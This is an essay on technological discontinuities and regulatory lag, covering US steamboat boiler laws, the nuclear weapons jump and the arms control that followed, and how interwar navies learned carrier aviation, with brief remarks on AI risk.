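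Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping up the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails the test leaks or tears instead of exploding. The act took as its standard a new boiler 42 inches across with plates a quarter of an inch thick, and allowed it to work at 110 pounds per square inch after a test at 165. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with that standard. For a thin cylinder of diameter d and plate thickness t, both in inches, the allowed pressure P comes to roughly

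P = 110 × (t / 0.25) × (42 / d)

An old 42-inch boiler with plates three-sixteenths of an inch thick would therefore get about 82 pounds.

The 42-inch boiler was part of the dominant design, which had settled by the end of the 1830s. Most western boats used a row of these cylinders, so one standard could cover most of the fleet. A law written in 1816 could not have used that standard because the design had not yet settled.

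The act also required boilers to hold enough water "whether such vessel is in motion or not", and made tampering with a safety valve a crime. Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke their licences for negligence. Many western owners supported the new system, in which the government, not the owners, paid the inspectors. They also got rid of the 1838 clause that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

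### Deaths before and after

The averages below are based on Langlois and colleagues' yearly rates and traffic estimates. The averages start in 1831 because the printed mileage for 1830, the most dangerous year, appears to repeat the 1828 figure by mistake.

| Years | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 7.9 | 92 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 10.8 | 111 | 92 |
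| 1853–1860 | 5.9 | 72 | 28 |

After the 1838 law, more people died each year, but traffic grew so fast that travel became safer per mile. Burke had described an unregulated system that failed until public outcry and informed opinion overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. Langlois and colleagues dispute this, because explosions had been getting rarer per mile since the 1820s. They credit better machinery and management, and suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than the laws. To separate the effect of the 1852 law from the trend, they estimated

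ln E = a − 0.176t + 1.75 ln A + 4.13 ln L − 1.05R

E is the number of explosions per million person-miles, t is the year, A is the average age of the boats, and L is the average number of people on board. R is 0 until 1852 and 1 afterwards. Since e^−1.05 is about 0.35, the explosion rate after the law was about 65% below the level expected from the other factors.

Other improvements came at nearly the same time, including glass water gauges and the "doctor pump", which fed the boilers while the boat was stopped. But Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect when they placed the break in the trend at 1848 or 1850, which supports the law as the cause. They project that the older trend would have led to a rate of 3.7 explosions per billion person-miles in 1860. The actual rate was already 2.2 in 1853, so the law seems to have brought more than seven years of progress at once.

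Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the 1838 law, though they didn't publish the model behind this result. Their yearly figures leave some doubt about it. Between 1833 and 1838 there were 20 to 26 explosions per billion person-miles each year, and from 1839 to 1852 there were never more than 15. Better boilers may explain the drop, but the threat of a manslaughter charge may also have made some crews more careful.

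The fall from 238 deaths in 1852 to 10 in 1853 exaggerates the effect of the second law, since explosions killed 114 people in 1854 and 137 in 1859. Compliance was patchy at first. According to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* (1853), most steamboats in one district still did not meet the requirements months after the law should have been in full force there, and the inspectors said there were too few of them. According to another notice in the magazine, the act exempted ferries, tugs and all steamers under 150 tons.

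The counts cover only boiler explosions on the western rivers, not fires or sinkings. Historians compiled them from newspapers, government reports and ship directories, which often disagree. White gives 81 deaths on the *Moselle*, while Langlois and colleagues give 151, and the difference is a quarter of their total for 1838.

### Three accounts of why law falls behind

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that a society's machines and materials usually change first, and that its laws and customs fit them poorly until they adapt. One of his main examples was industrial accidents, which became a serious problem in American factories decades before the states passed workers' compensation laws. The boiler laws show a lag of similar length, but Ogburn's account doesn't explain what determines how long a lag lasts. In Britain,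 the response depended on where the boiler was. Bartrip's *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) describes how Parliament passed safety laws for trains in 1840 and passenger steamships in 1851, but explosions of stationary boilers on land, which also killed many people, did not lead to regular state inspection.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Steamboats fit the early part of this dilemma if knowing the harm includes knowing its causes. People saw in 1816 that boilers could kill, but the 1824 proposal would have targeted all high-pressure boilers because nobody yet knew which faults mattered.

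The later part of this history fits the pattern poorly. Steamboat tonnage was about fourteen times larger in 1852 than in 1825, yet Congress found the industry easier to regulate. Owners could keep high-pressure steam as long as they tested and maintained their boilers. The boats also wore out quickly, with an average age of little more than three years, so new equipment soon replaced old. Owners of line-shaft factories had much more reason to keep their old technology, because they could run it profitably for decades. By 1852 the steamboat industry also had its own reasons to want federal inspectors.

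In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the American legal scholar Gary Marchant describes a "pacing problem" in which technology changes faster and faster while legislatures, regulators and courts stay slow or become slower. Traffic on the rivers did grow very fast, but the basic engine hardly changed between the two laws, so Congress had fourteen years to regulate much the same machine. It also moved quickly after the *Moselle*, and passed the weaker law. The pacing problem appears more clearly in the 1852 act, which allowed only wrought iron in new boilers. That suited the boats of the time but would have kept out a boiler made of a better metal until Congress changed the law.

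Disasters set the timing of several of the bills, though none of these accounts gives them much weight. White attributes the regulation to fear of sudden, random death rather than to any change in Americans' political ideals. Langlois and colleagues report that steamboat travel was about as dangerous per mile as car travel was for much of the twentieth century, though they note that the figures aren't fully comparable. People reacted to the explosion of the *Moselle* rather than to the risk per mile.

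### Whether societies used to absorb shocks better

Gabe and Shimi claim in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (2026) that the gap has widened in recent decades. They say a new technology brings a "shock" because destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones. In their account, laws, customs and treaties then absorb the shock, as they did with nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. They argue that societies now do this less well because technology develops faster and the institutions have become weaker and more rigid.

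The boiler record fits the pattern they describe, in which a new danger is followed by rules that reduce it. But it is a poor example of a time when institutions coped well. Congress took 36 years to pass an effective law against a danger that killed people in public, on boats that two presidents had used, and it had the Franklin Institute's results for 16 of those years. Showing that institutions have declined would require comparing regulatory lags for old and new technologies, measured in the same way. One slow nineteenth-century case can't show that today's institutions are as good as the old ones, but it does make the past a less impressive standard.

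The harm also had a different cause. People died in the ordinary use of steamboats, not through some destructive use of boilers, and the makers and crews did not yet understand the equipment. Much of the improvement came from shipbuilders and mechanics who made better parts, and Congress had little to do with it.

Lawmakers learned from about 260 explosions on the western rivers between 1831 and 1860, none of which threatened the country as a whole. Gabe and Shimi fear that AI could cause human extinction, which would leave no chance to learn this way.

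## Nuclear weapons: the largest measured jump and the institutions built after it

Nuclear weapons get their energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, while earlier explosives depended on chemical reactions. The United States tested the first one in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. Weight for weight, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki was about 2,400 times as powerful as the best chemical explosive. Congress passed a law governing the technology within a year, but countries took 23 years to agree on a treaty to limit its spread.

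### Counting a jump in years

Engineers compare explosives by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. The Nagasaki bomb, known as Fat Man, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, so its relative effectiveness was about 4,500. According to Grace, the relative effectiveness of chemical explosives had risen from about 0.5 to 2 over the previous thousand years.

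The years-of-progress measure converts a gap like this into time. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from a research group that studies the future of AI, defines the size of a jump as

jump = (years the old trend would have needed) − (years that actually passed)

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is 200 units higher, or 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a record that stays flat for a century and then catches up with its old trend counts as a jump of zero years.

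The old trend can be a steady percentage or a steady amount each year. For explosives, a steady percentage (an exponential trend) gives

yearly rate: ln(2 / 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.00139, or about 0.14%

jump: ln(4,500 / 2) / 0.00139 ≈ 5,600 years

A steady amount (a linear trend) gives

yearly rate: (2 − 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0015

jump: (4,500 − 2) / 0.0015 ≈ 3,000,000 years

The best chemical explosive dated from only three years earlier, so the subtraction hardly changes the result. The linear figure is about ten times as long as modern humans have existed. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, using an exponential trend and slightly different starting figures. An exponential trend that leaves out early gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years.

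When it is unclear which curve fits, AI Impacts leans towards an exponential, which is cautious because it makes large jumps look smaller. The explosives record has only a handful of data points over eleven centuries, too few to show which curve is right. Every version of the estimate puts the jump at thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but the exact number depends mostly on the curve.

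### Where the jump came from

Physicists discovered fission, the splitting of a nucleus, only in December 1938. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* attributes the delay before 1945 to ignorance rather than a decision not to invest. Even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons impossible a few years before they existed. Once the American government took the idea seriously, it spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb.

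AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. People often attribute it to the chain reaction, which needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass. One kilogram of uranium releases as much energy as about 17,000 tonnes of TNT if all of it splits. Fat Man released far less energy per kilogram, because only about a kilogram of its plutonium split and most of its weight was other material, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that the best explosive of 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT. That is a gain of about 60% a year for fifteen years, after a thousand years at 0.14%.

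Nuclear material also changes abruptly at its critical mass, when adding a little more takes a pile from almost inert to extremely reactive. Grace points out that writers who compare nuclear weapons with AI usually mean this change, and that it is unrelated to the jump in explosive power.

The size of the jump also depends on what one measures. By AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. A bomb like Fat Man cost about $335 million to make and had an explosive force of 20,000 tons, which comes to about $16,800 a ton, or about $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. Nuclear weapons were therefore not clearly cheaper for the same explosive force. The estimates are rough. They include the cost of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive in an ordinary one,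 and they leave out aircraft and crews.

A large explosion wastes energy as well. Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), in *The Absolute Weapon*, a book by scholars at Yale, explain that a bomb's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its energy. The area it destroys then grows with the two-thirds power, and

20,000^(2/3) ≈ 740

so a bomb of 20,000 tons destroys about as much ground as 740 bombs of one ton each. On this measure the jump is much smaller, though still very large. Ordinary bombing would have needed at least 500 flights to do to Hiroshima what one aircraft did.

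### Ten jumps of more than a century

The figure for explosives comes from AI Impacts' study of technological trends, which Grace reported on in 2020. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, some by asking on Facebook and Quora or offering a cash reward for good examples, and others by searching for graphs with sudden rises. The researchers then looked for measures with usable historical data, and left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) counts 38 trends in about 21 areas, one more trend than Grace gives at the start of her report.

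The researchers calculated the jump at every new record and kept the 63 that were ten years or more. A researcher then judged whether each was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the old trend. Fifteen were, and ten of those were jumps of more than a century. The last column of the table is calculated from the records the group collected.

| Event | Record | Years ahead of trend | Multiple of the old record |
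|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 8,500 | 5 |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 32 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 | 5 to 6 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 78 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | 4 |
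| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | 132 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | 7,000 | 2,400 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | 35 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest threshold temperature | 140 | 2.7 |

Nuclear weapons beat the old record by a far larger multiple than the Pyramid of Djoser did, but the pyramid's jump equals more years of progress at the earlier rate, because builders had taken thousands of years to go from heights of 5 metres to 13. The Eiffel Tower's jump equals about 10,000 years of progress, but AI Impacts leaves it out of its list of ten because the earlier trend was too unclear.

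The size of the jump measured for the telegraph depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts timed a message of 140 characters. The 1858 cable, which worked for about a month, took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one clear jump of more than a century, and 20 (53%) had at least one jump of ten years or more, whether clear or not. The clear jumps of more than a century accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress on average.

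Jumps were most common in product features that are useful but aren't the main purpose of the work, such as the size of ships. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This may be because people look hard for small improvements in what they care about most, and so find them steadily. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, fits this explanation. Its shells rose about 25 miles, but they carried little explosive and couldn't be aimed at anything smaller than a city. Artillery makers may have been able to build such a gun for years without having a reason to.

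### Jumps and faster growth

In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

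Part of the link comes from how jumps are measured. In the mid-1950s the speed record for aircraft began rising by 129 miles an hour each year, up from 16. If two records on the faster trend are two years apart, the second is 258 miles an hour higher, which is 16 years of progress on the old trend. Subtracting the two years that passed leaves a jump of 14 years, although the only sudden change was in the rate of progress.

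The finding also gives the share of sharp changes that came with jumps, whereas a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often faster growth follows. Of the twenty trends with jumps, 14 (70%) had a sharp change at the same time. The pyramids show the risk of relying on this figure. After a century of rapid gains in height, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

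### How common such jumps are

AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so it describes its 32% figure as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. He judged each one mostly by reading its entry, and found a discontinuity in 19, a possible one in 13 and probably none in 18. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He assumed that about a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which leaves 4 of the 50, or 8%.

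That last step is a guess with some support. AI Impacts had measured seven of the technologies that Sempere thought might have had big jumps, and three of them passed its tests. The same proportion of his 12 would be about 5 of the 50, or 10%. Sempere admits that his interest in the subject may have led him to see too many jumps. The two studies also count different things, since one technology can have several trends. Still, one in ten is probably a better starting point than one in three for the rough chance that a technology will ever have such a jump.

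### What armed forces had assumed

The bomb disrupted existing know-how less than its power might suggest. The physics and the plants for making uranium and plutonium were new, but Fat Man used ordinary explosives to compress its core, and an existing type of bomber carried it. The larger change was in how the weapon was used. No country has dropped a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, yet armed forces reorganized around the possibility that one would.

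Bernard Brodie, a Yale scholar who had written on naval history, was among the first to work out which military assumptions no longer held, including the assumption that a defence succeeds if it stops most of an attack. On August 28, 1944, 101 German flying bombs approached England and only four reached London, the defence's best result of the campaign. Brodie observed that the survivors would not have thought well of the defence if those four bombs had been atomic. Cities and warships had always been able to absorb some hits, but they might not survive a single atomic one.

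Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, another chapter of the Yale book, argued that the main change was speed. Ordinary bombs could destroy a city, but an atomic attack might destroy all of a country's major cities within days. The American army still planned to keep a small force in peacetime and expand it after war broke out, as it had done in both world wars. But an attack on the cities would destroy the factories meant to supply the expansion. Sea power also needed time, since a navy usually wins by cutting off supplies over months or years.

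Brodie argued that the purpose of the military had to change as well. It had existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker had no reason to fear retaliation. If both sides could strike back, even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the destruction. A good chance of retaliation, or a belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack. Brodie therefore wanted a separate force, spread out and partly underground, that could strike back after the cities had been destroyed.

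He saw a difficult gap in his own argument. Fear of the bomb might stop great powers from attacking one another but encourage them to threaten weaker countries, until a crisis escalated beyond their control. The Korean War began four years later.

Some military officers thought the change was exaggerated. A few in the air force said two days of routine bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Brodie and colleagues answered that 500 bombers with atomic bombs could have destroyed 500 such cities in the same two days.

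Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) says that Brodie got some predictions wrong but that nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future. One mistake was that he saw little role for the navy in atomic war. From 1960, American submarines carried nuclear missiles, and because they could hide, they came close to the safe retaliatory force he had asked for.

### Why domestic control took a year

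President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all nuclear material in the country and of the plants that made it, and imposed strict secrecy.

Congress had taken 36 years to pass an effective law on steamboat boilers, but this time it had several advantages. The government already owned the factories, the material and the bombs, so it had no private owners to persuade or inspect. Nobody disputed the danger or needed experiments to establish its cause. The main argument was over how much power military officers should have, and a single legislature could settle that with a vote. Brodie similarly urged planners to remember the vast difference between what a country could do alone and what required other countries' agreement.

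Congress passed the law quickly, but the law did not deal with every danger. The commission had to both promote nuclear energy and make it safe, and Congress did not give those jobs to separate agencies until the 1970s. The secrecy rules also ended cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to make its own, and it tested one in 1952.

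### Why international control took two decades

| Date | Event | Years after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| August 1946 | Atomic Energy Act | 1 |
| December 1946 | United Nations vote on the Baruch Plan, without Soviet support | 1 |
| August 1949 | First Soviet test | 4 |
| July 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 12 |
| June 1963 | Hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow | 18 |
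| July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | 23 |

Frederick Dunn, who wrote the introduction for Brodie and colleagues, described the obstacle to international control before any negotiations began. No higher authority could impose control on states, so they would have to agree to it. But a state that secretly broke a ban could dominate all those that kept it, and the more faithfully the others had disarmed, the more it would gain. Inspection would therefore have to be almost infallible, and states would have to believe that it was. And an international body could hardly decide on a response before an attack was over.

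The Baruch Plan failed for much the same reasons. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities, inspect countries and punish violations, and no state could veto the punishments. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls to follow. The American sequence required the Soviet Union to accept inspection while its rival still had bombs, and the Soviet sequence required the United States to disarm before it could inspect other countries. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. It went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

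Later agreements required less of governments. The IAEA, which grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, helped countries develop nuclear power and inspected some of their nuclear material to check that it wasn't used in weapons. The hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, didn't require either side to give up anything. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two governments had taken hours to arrive. They agreed to set up the hotline eight months after that crisis, 18 years after the first atomic bombs.

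The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they were promised help with nuclear power and negotiations towards disarmament.

Dunn had suggested a way past the obstacle in 1946. If no inspection could be perfect, the threat of retaliation could still reduce what a cheat stood to gain. By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of weapons, many of them in submarines and underground silos. A newcomer with a few secret bombs could no longer dominate them, so they could accept inspections that might miss something. This explains why a treaty was possible, but it explains less well why the treaty came when it did. The French test of 1960 and the Chinese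 test of 1964 also gave the American and Soviet governments a common reason to act.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have limited the spread of nuclear weapons reasonably well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. But American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also removed much of their reason to build bombs, and the two effects are hard to separate. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left before its first test. The treaty did little to limit the arsenals of the five nuclear states it recognized.

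### What the monopoly was worth

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 to August 1949. Brodie had called its monopoly "bound to be short-lived" and expected both sides in a future war to know how to make the bomb within five to ten years. The Soviet Union did so in less than four. Its first bomb closely followed the design of Fat Man, which spies had passed on. The Americans had also shown that a bomb was possible, which their own scientists had not known when they started.

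The bombs helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much they mattered compared with the Soviet attack on Japanese forces the same week. After the war, its nuclear monopoly made it easier for the United States to bring its soldiers home while promising to protect Western Europe. The monopoly did not win Soviet agreement to the Baruch Plan, or prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and the blockade of West Berlin that June.

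One reason is that the arsenal was small. By the end of the Bikini Atoll tests in summer 1946, the United States had built nine bombs and used five, according to AI Impacts. It had only about fifty in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country the size of the Soviet Union. Starting a war to preserve the monopoly would also have meant attacking a recent ally, and Brodie thought the Constitution appeared to forbid striking first.

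In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and four months later Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in November 1955, so the second American lead lasted three years.

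## Aircraft carriers: why the inventor fell behind faster learners

An aircraft carrier is a warship on which aircraft can take off and land at sea. Britain completed the first with a full-length flat deck, HMS *Argus*, in September 1918. By 1939, the American and Japanese navies flew more and generally better aircraft from their best carriers than Britain did. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* draws the usual lesson that successful navies stand out by mastering the use of new tools, not merely by inventing them. The broader claim is that a discontinuity favours whoever learns fastest.

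Carrier performance improved gradually because aircraft improved by small steps. The use of carriers changed abruptly in 1941 and 1942, when they replaced battleships as the most important ships in a fleet. A battleship's guns reached about 20 miles, while a carrier's aircraft reached about 200. Sailors still needed seamanship, gunnery and engineering, but they also had to learn how to run a busy airfield on a moving ship, which nobody knew how to do in 1918.

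Britain was one of several inventors of the aircraft carrier. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Covered Wagon* credits the French engineer Clément Ader with describing a flat-topped carrier in 1909, and Eugene Ely flew an aircraft off an American cruiser in 1910. But the British were the first to make carriers work in war. In July 1918 seven fighters from HMS *Furious* attacked a German airship base and destroyed two airships.

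### The three navies in 1939

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier tonnage allowed by the Washington Treaty of 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Main carriers in service, September 1939 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Largest air group on one ship (approximate) | 60 | 80 | 70 |

Britain had the most carriers but fell behind in aircraft. Its main naval torpedo plane, the Swordfish, was a biplane with a top speed of about 140 miles an hour, roughly 100 slower than its Japanese equivalent. The gap persisted through the war. When British carriers attacked oil plants in Sumatra in January 1945, only 12 of the 124 aircraft were British designs (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*, 2011), and the rest came from American factories.

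Although British crews were behind in some areas, they were good at flying at night, and in November 1940 twenty-one Swordfish put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour at Taranto.

### Who controlled the aircraft

In April 1918, five months before *Argus* was ready, Britain merged its army and navy air services into the Royal Air Force (RAF). The Admiralty then built the carriers while the Air Ministry chose and bought the aircraft. Both services supplied pilots, and from 1924 naval officers who flew also held RAF ranks. The RAF cared most about bombers and later about defending Britain, so it gave naval aircraft little attention. Most of the navy's experienced airmen had moved to the RAF in 1918, so few future admirals had flying experience. Any improvement that involved the ship, the aircraft and the pilots' training required both ministries to agree. The navy regained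 full control of carrier aviation only in May 1939.

The US Navy kept its aircraft and in 1921 gained a Bureau of Aeronautics to manage them. According to Hone and colleagues, the bureau had unusually wide powers. It decided what new aircraft the navy needed, drew up the budget for them, ran a factory, and controlled pilots' training and to some extent their promotion. Its officers came from the fleet and returned to it. In 1926 Congress required carrier captains to have flying qualifications, which gave ambitious older officers a reason to get them. William Halsey, who later commanded carriers against Japan, qualified as a pilot at 52.

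Two other institutions gave the bureau evidence. Officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played war games on paper under detailed rules, and the fleet held large exercises at sea, usually once a year. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017) describes how results from the games shaped the exercises and how results from the exercises informed the rules of the games.

### Learning on the *Langley*

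The first American carrier, USS *Langley*, was a converted coal ship. The first plane took off from its deck in October 1922, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Langley (CV-1)*. Britain had completed the carrier *Argus* four years earlier.

By then the games at Newport had begun to show what a carrier would need. William Sims, the college's president, wanted to know how many aircraft it would take to seriously damage a fleet. CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, traces the size of later carriers and details of their decks to the answers. A battleship fires continuously, but a carrier delivers its power in what Hone and colleagues call a "pulse", because its aircraft strike together and then have to land, refuel and rearm.

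Simple arithmetic shows why the size of the pulse matters. Suppose a fleet's defences can stop ten aircraft in any one attack. Then

three attacks by 14 aircraft: 3 × (14 − 10) = 12 get through

one attack by 42 aircraft: 42 − 10 = 32 get through

At first, *Langley* could not launch many aircraft at once. It flew about 14 when Captain Joseph Reeves, fresh from the War College, took over the battle fleet's air squadrons in 1925. According to the U.S. Navy, senior commanders used the ship mostly for defence. Reeves drew up a long list of questions that nobody could answer and, Sea History (2022) recounts, told his pilots that they had to become a school before they could become an air force.

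Crews soon learned to launch quickly. Naval Gazing (2025), a naval history blog, puts the interval between take-offs at under 10 seconds when the aircraft stood ready at the back of the deck. Landing was the bottleneck, because the crew had to send each aircraft down to the hangar before the next could land. If N aircraft return together and one lands every R seconds, the last has to stay in the air for an extra

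(N − 1) × R seconds

If clearing the deck after each landing takes five minutes, the last of 36 aircraft waits 175 minutes to land. Many aircraft of the time could not have stayed in the air that long after an attack.

The solution was a wire barrier across the middle of the deck. Each arriving aircraft taxied forward past it, and the crew raised the barrier again to protect the parked aircraft from the next one to land. No aircraft had to go below until the whole group had landed. Hone and colleagues date this practice to 1925. According to HistoryCentral, one squadron made 127 landings in a day in August 1926, and it later landed 12 aircraft in 21 minutes when the ship ran into mist. At that rate of one every 105 seconds, the last of 36 aircraft would wait about an hour to land. Parking on deck also meant that the hangar no longer limited how many aircraft a ship could carry. Within about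 three years *Langley*, with the same hull, was flying up to 42.

In the 1929 exercise, the much larger USS *Saratoga* launched about 70 aircraft in a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. Hone and colleagues regard this exercise as proof that a carrier could do what the games had predicted. It also showed that carriers were vulnerable, since umpires ruled that the defenders had sunk *Saratoga* later the same day.

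The exercises and games also guided aircraft purchases. The bureau's 1934 torpedo plane design could fly 700 miles with a 1,000-pound torpedo, and its 1939 design could fly 1,200 miles with 1,600 pounds. As an example of the benefit in battle, Friedman cites Midway in June 1942, where three American carriers operated as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

### What the Americans did not learn

Friedman thinks the war games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to victory in the Pacific. The games used better aircraft than the navy had at the time, so players could explore a war some years away. He credits the games with teaching officers that a campaign would use up aircraft and pilots very fast, and that bombs would often put flight decks out of action. The navy therefore planned to train many more pilots and built decks that crews could repair quickly.

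Of the Japanese carriers *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, only *Shōkaku* was damaged in the Battle of the Coral Sea, though he says that both missed Midway because of damage from that battle. *Zuikaku* stayed behind because it had lost too many aircraft and crews, which illustrates his point about pilots better than his point about decks.

The games' influence had limits. Friedman himself reports that the college lost most of its influence after 1934, and that the building plans of 1939 and 1940 favoured battleships. The games also left out a large submarine campaign against Japanese trade, which was one of the most effective parts of the real war.

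The Americans also failed to work out how to defend a carrier. In 1936 Reeves, by then commander of the whole fleet, wrote to Washington that "THE FLEET MUST HAVE AIRPLANES THAT CAN FIGHT OTHER AIRPLANES." Officers at the bureau disputed his argument. When they did ask for a stronger, twin-engine fighter, the fleet insisted that it land at no more than 65 miles an hour, which ruled out the most powerful designs. One captain suggested changing how pilots landed, but Hone and colleagues found no sign that senior officers took up the idea.

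The solution came from British carriers in the Mediterranean, which in 1940 used radar and trained controllers to guide their fighters towards Italian bombers. American observers reported on the method, and Halsey tested it in exercises in the summer of 1941.

The Signal (2025) describes an argument by Matthew Tattar of the Naval War College that armed forces copy and counter new technology so quickly that being first soon stops mattering. The radar example supports him, but it dates from wartime, when the British were sharing their methods. Between the wars, the two navies hid their advances from each other. Britain fitted a deck barrier only around 1939, more than a decade after *Langley* got one, so in peacetime a navy could keep a lead in methods for a long time.

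### Horowitz on who can adopt

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, offers a general theory of which countries adopt a new way of fighting. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the same title, a country needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organization able to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. The money required depends mostly on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. An organization changes more easily if it is young, spends a good deal on experiments and defines its purpose broadly.

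In Horowitz's theory, an innovation that is cheap and needs little reorganization spreads fast and gives nobody a long advantage. If it is cheap but needs major reorganization, newcomers can overtake the established powers. Carriers are expensive and need major reorganization, so the theory predicts that few states will adopt them, those that succeed will have a long advantage, and the rest will look for substitutes.

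France had one slow carrier in 1939. Germany and Italy each began building carriers but never put one into service. Al Jundi's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* discusses the Soviet navy, which had money and expertise but never built a carrier comparable to the American ones. It relied on submarines and long-range missiles instead. China commissioned its first carrier only in 2012.

Some of these countries may have had less use for carriers. Italian planners thought land-based aircraft could cover the Mediterranean, and the Soviet Union was mainly a land power. Their absence from the list fits the theory, but a lack of need alone could also explain it.

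Horowitz's theory is also better at explaining whether a country adopts carriers than how well it uses them. Britain met the financial condition and adopted them, but its difficulty was organizational because the people who had to change worked for two services. By Horowitz's measure of age, the change should have been hardest for the Royal Navy, the oldest of the three navies, and easiest for Japan's, the youngest. In 1941 Japan was the first to group six carriers into one striking force, which sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor.

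### Kuo on harmful innovation

Fast change can also weaken an armed force. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, argues that this is most likely when a country's commitments exceed its resources. Its military leaders gamble on a new capability they hope will close the gap, and fund it by cutting back older ones before they have good evidence that the new one works. In war they find that the new capability can't do the job alone and that the enemy can exploit the loss of the old ones.

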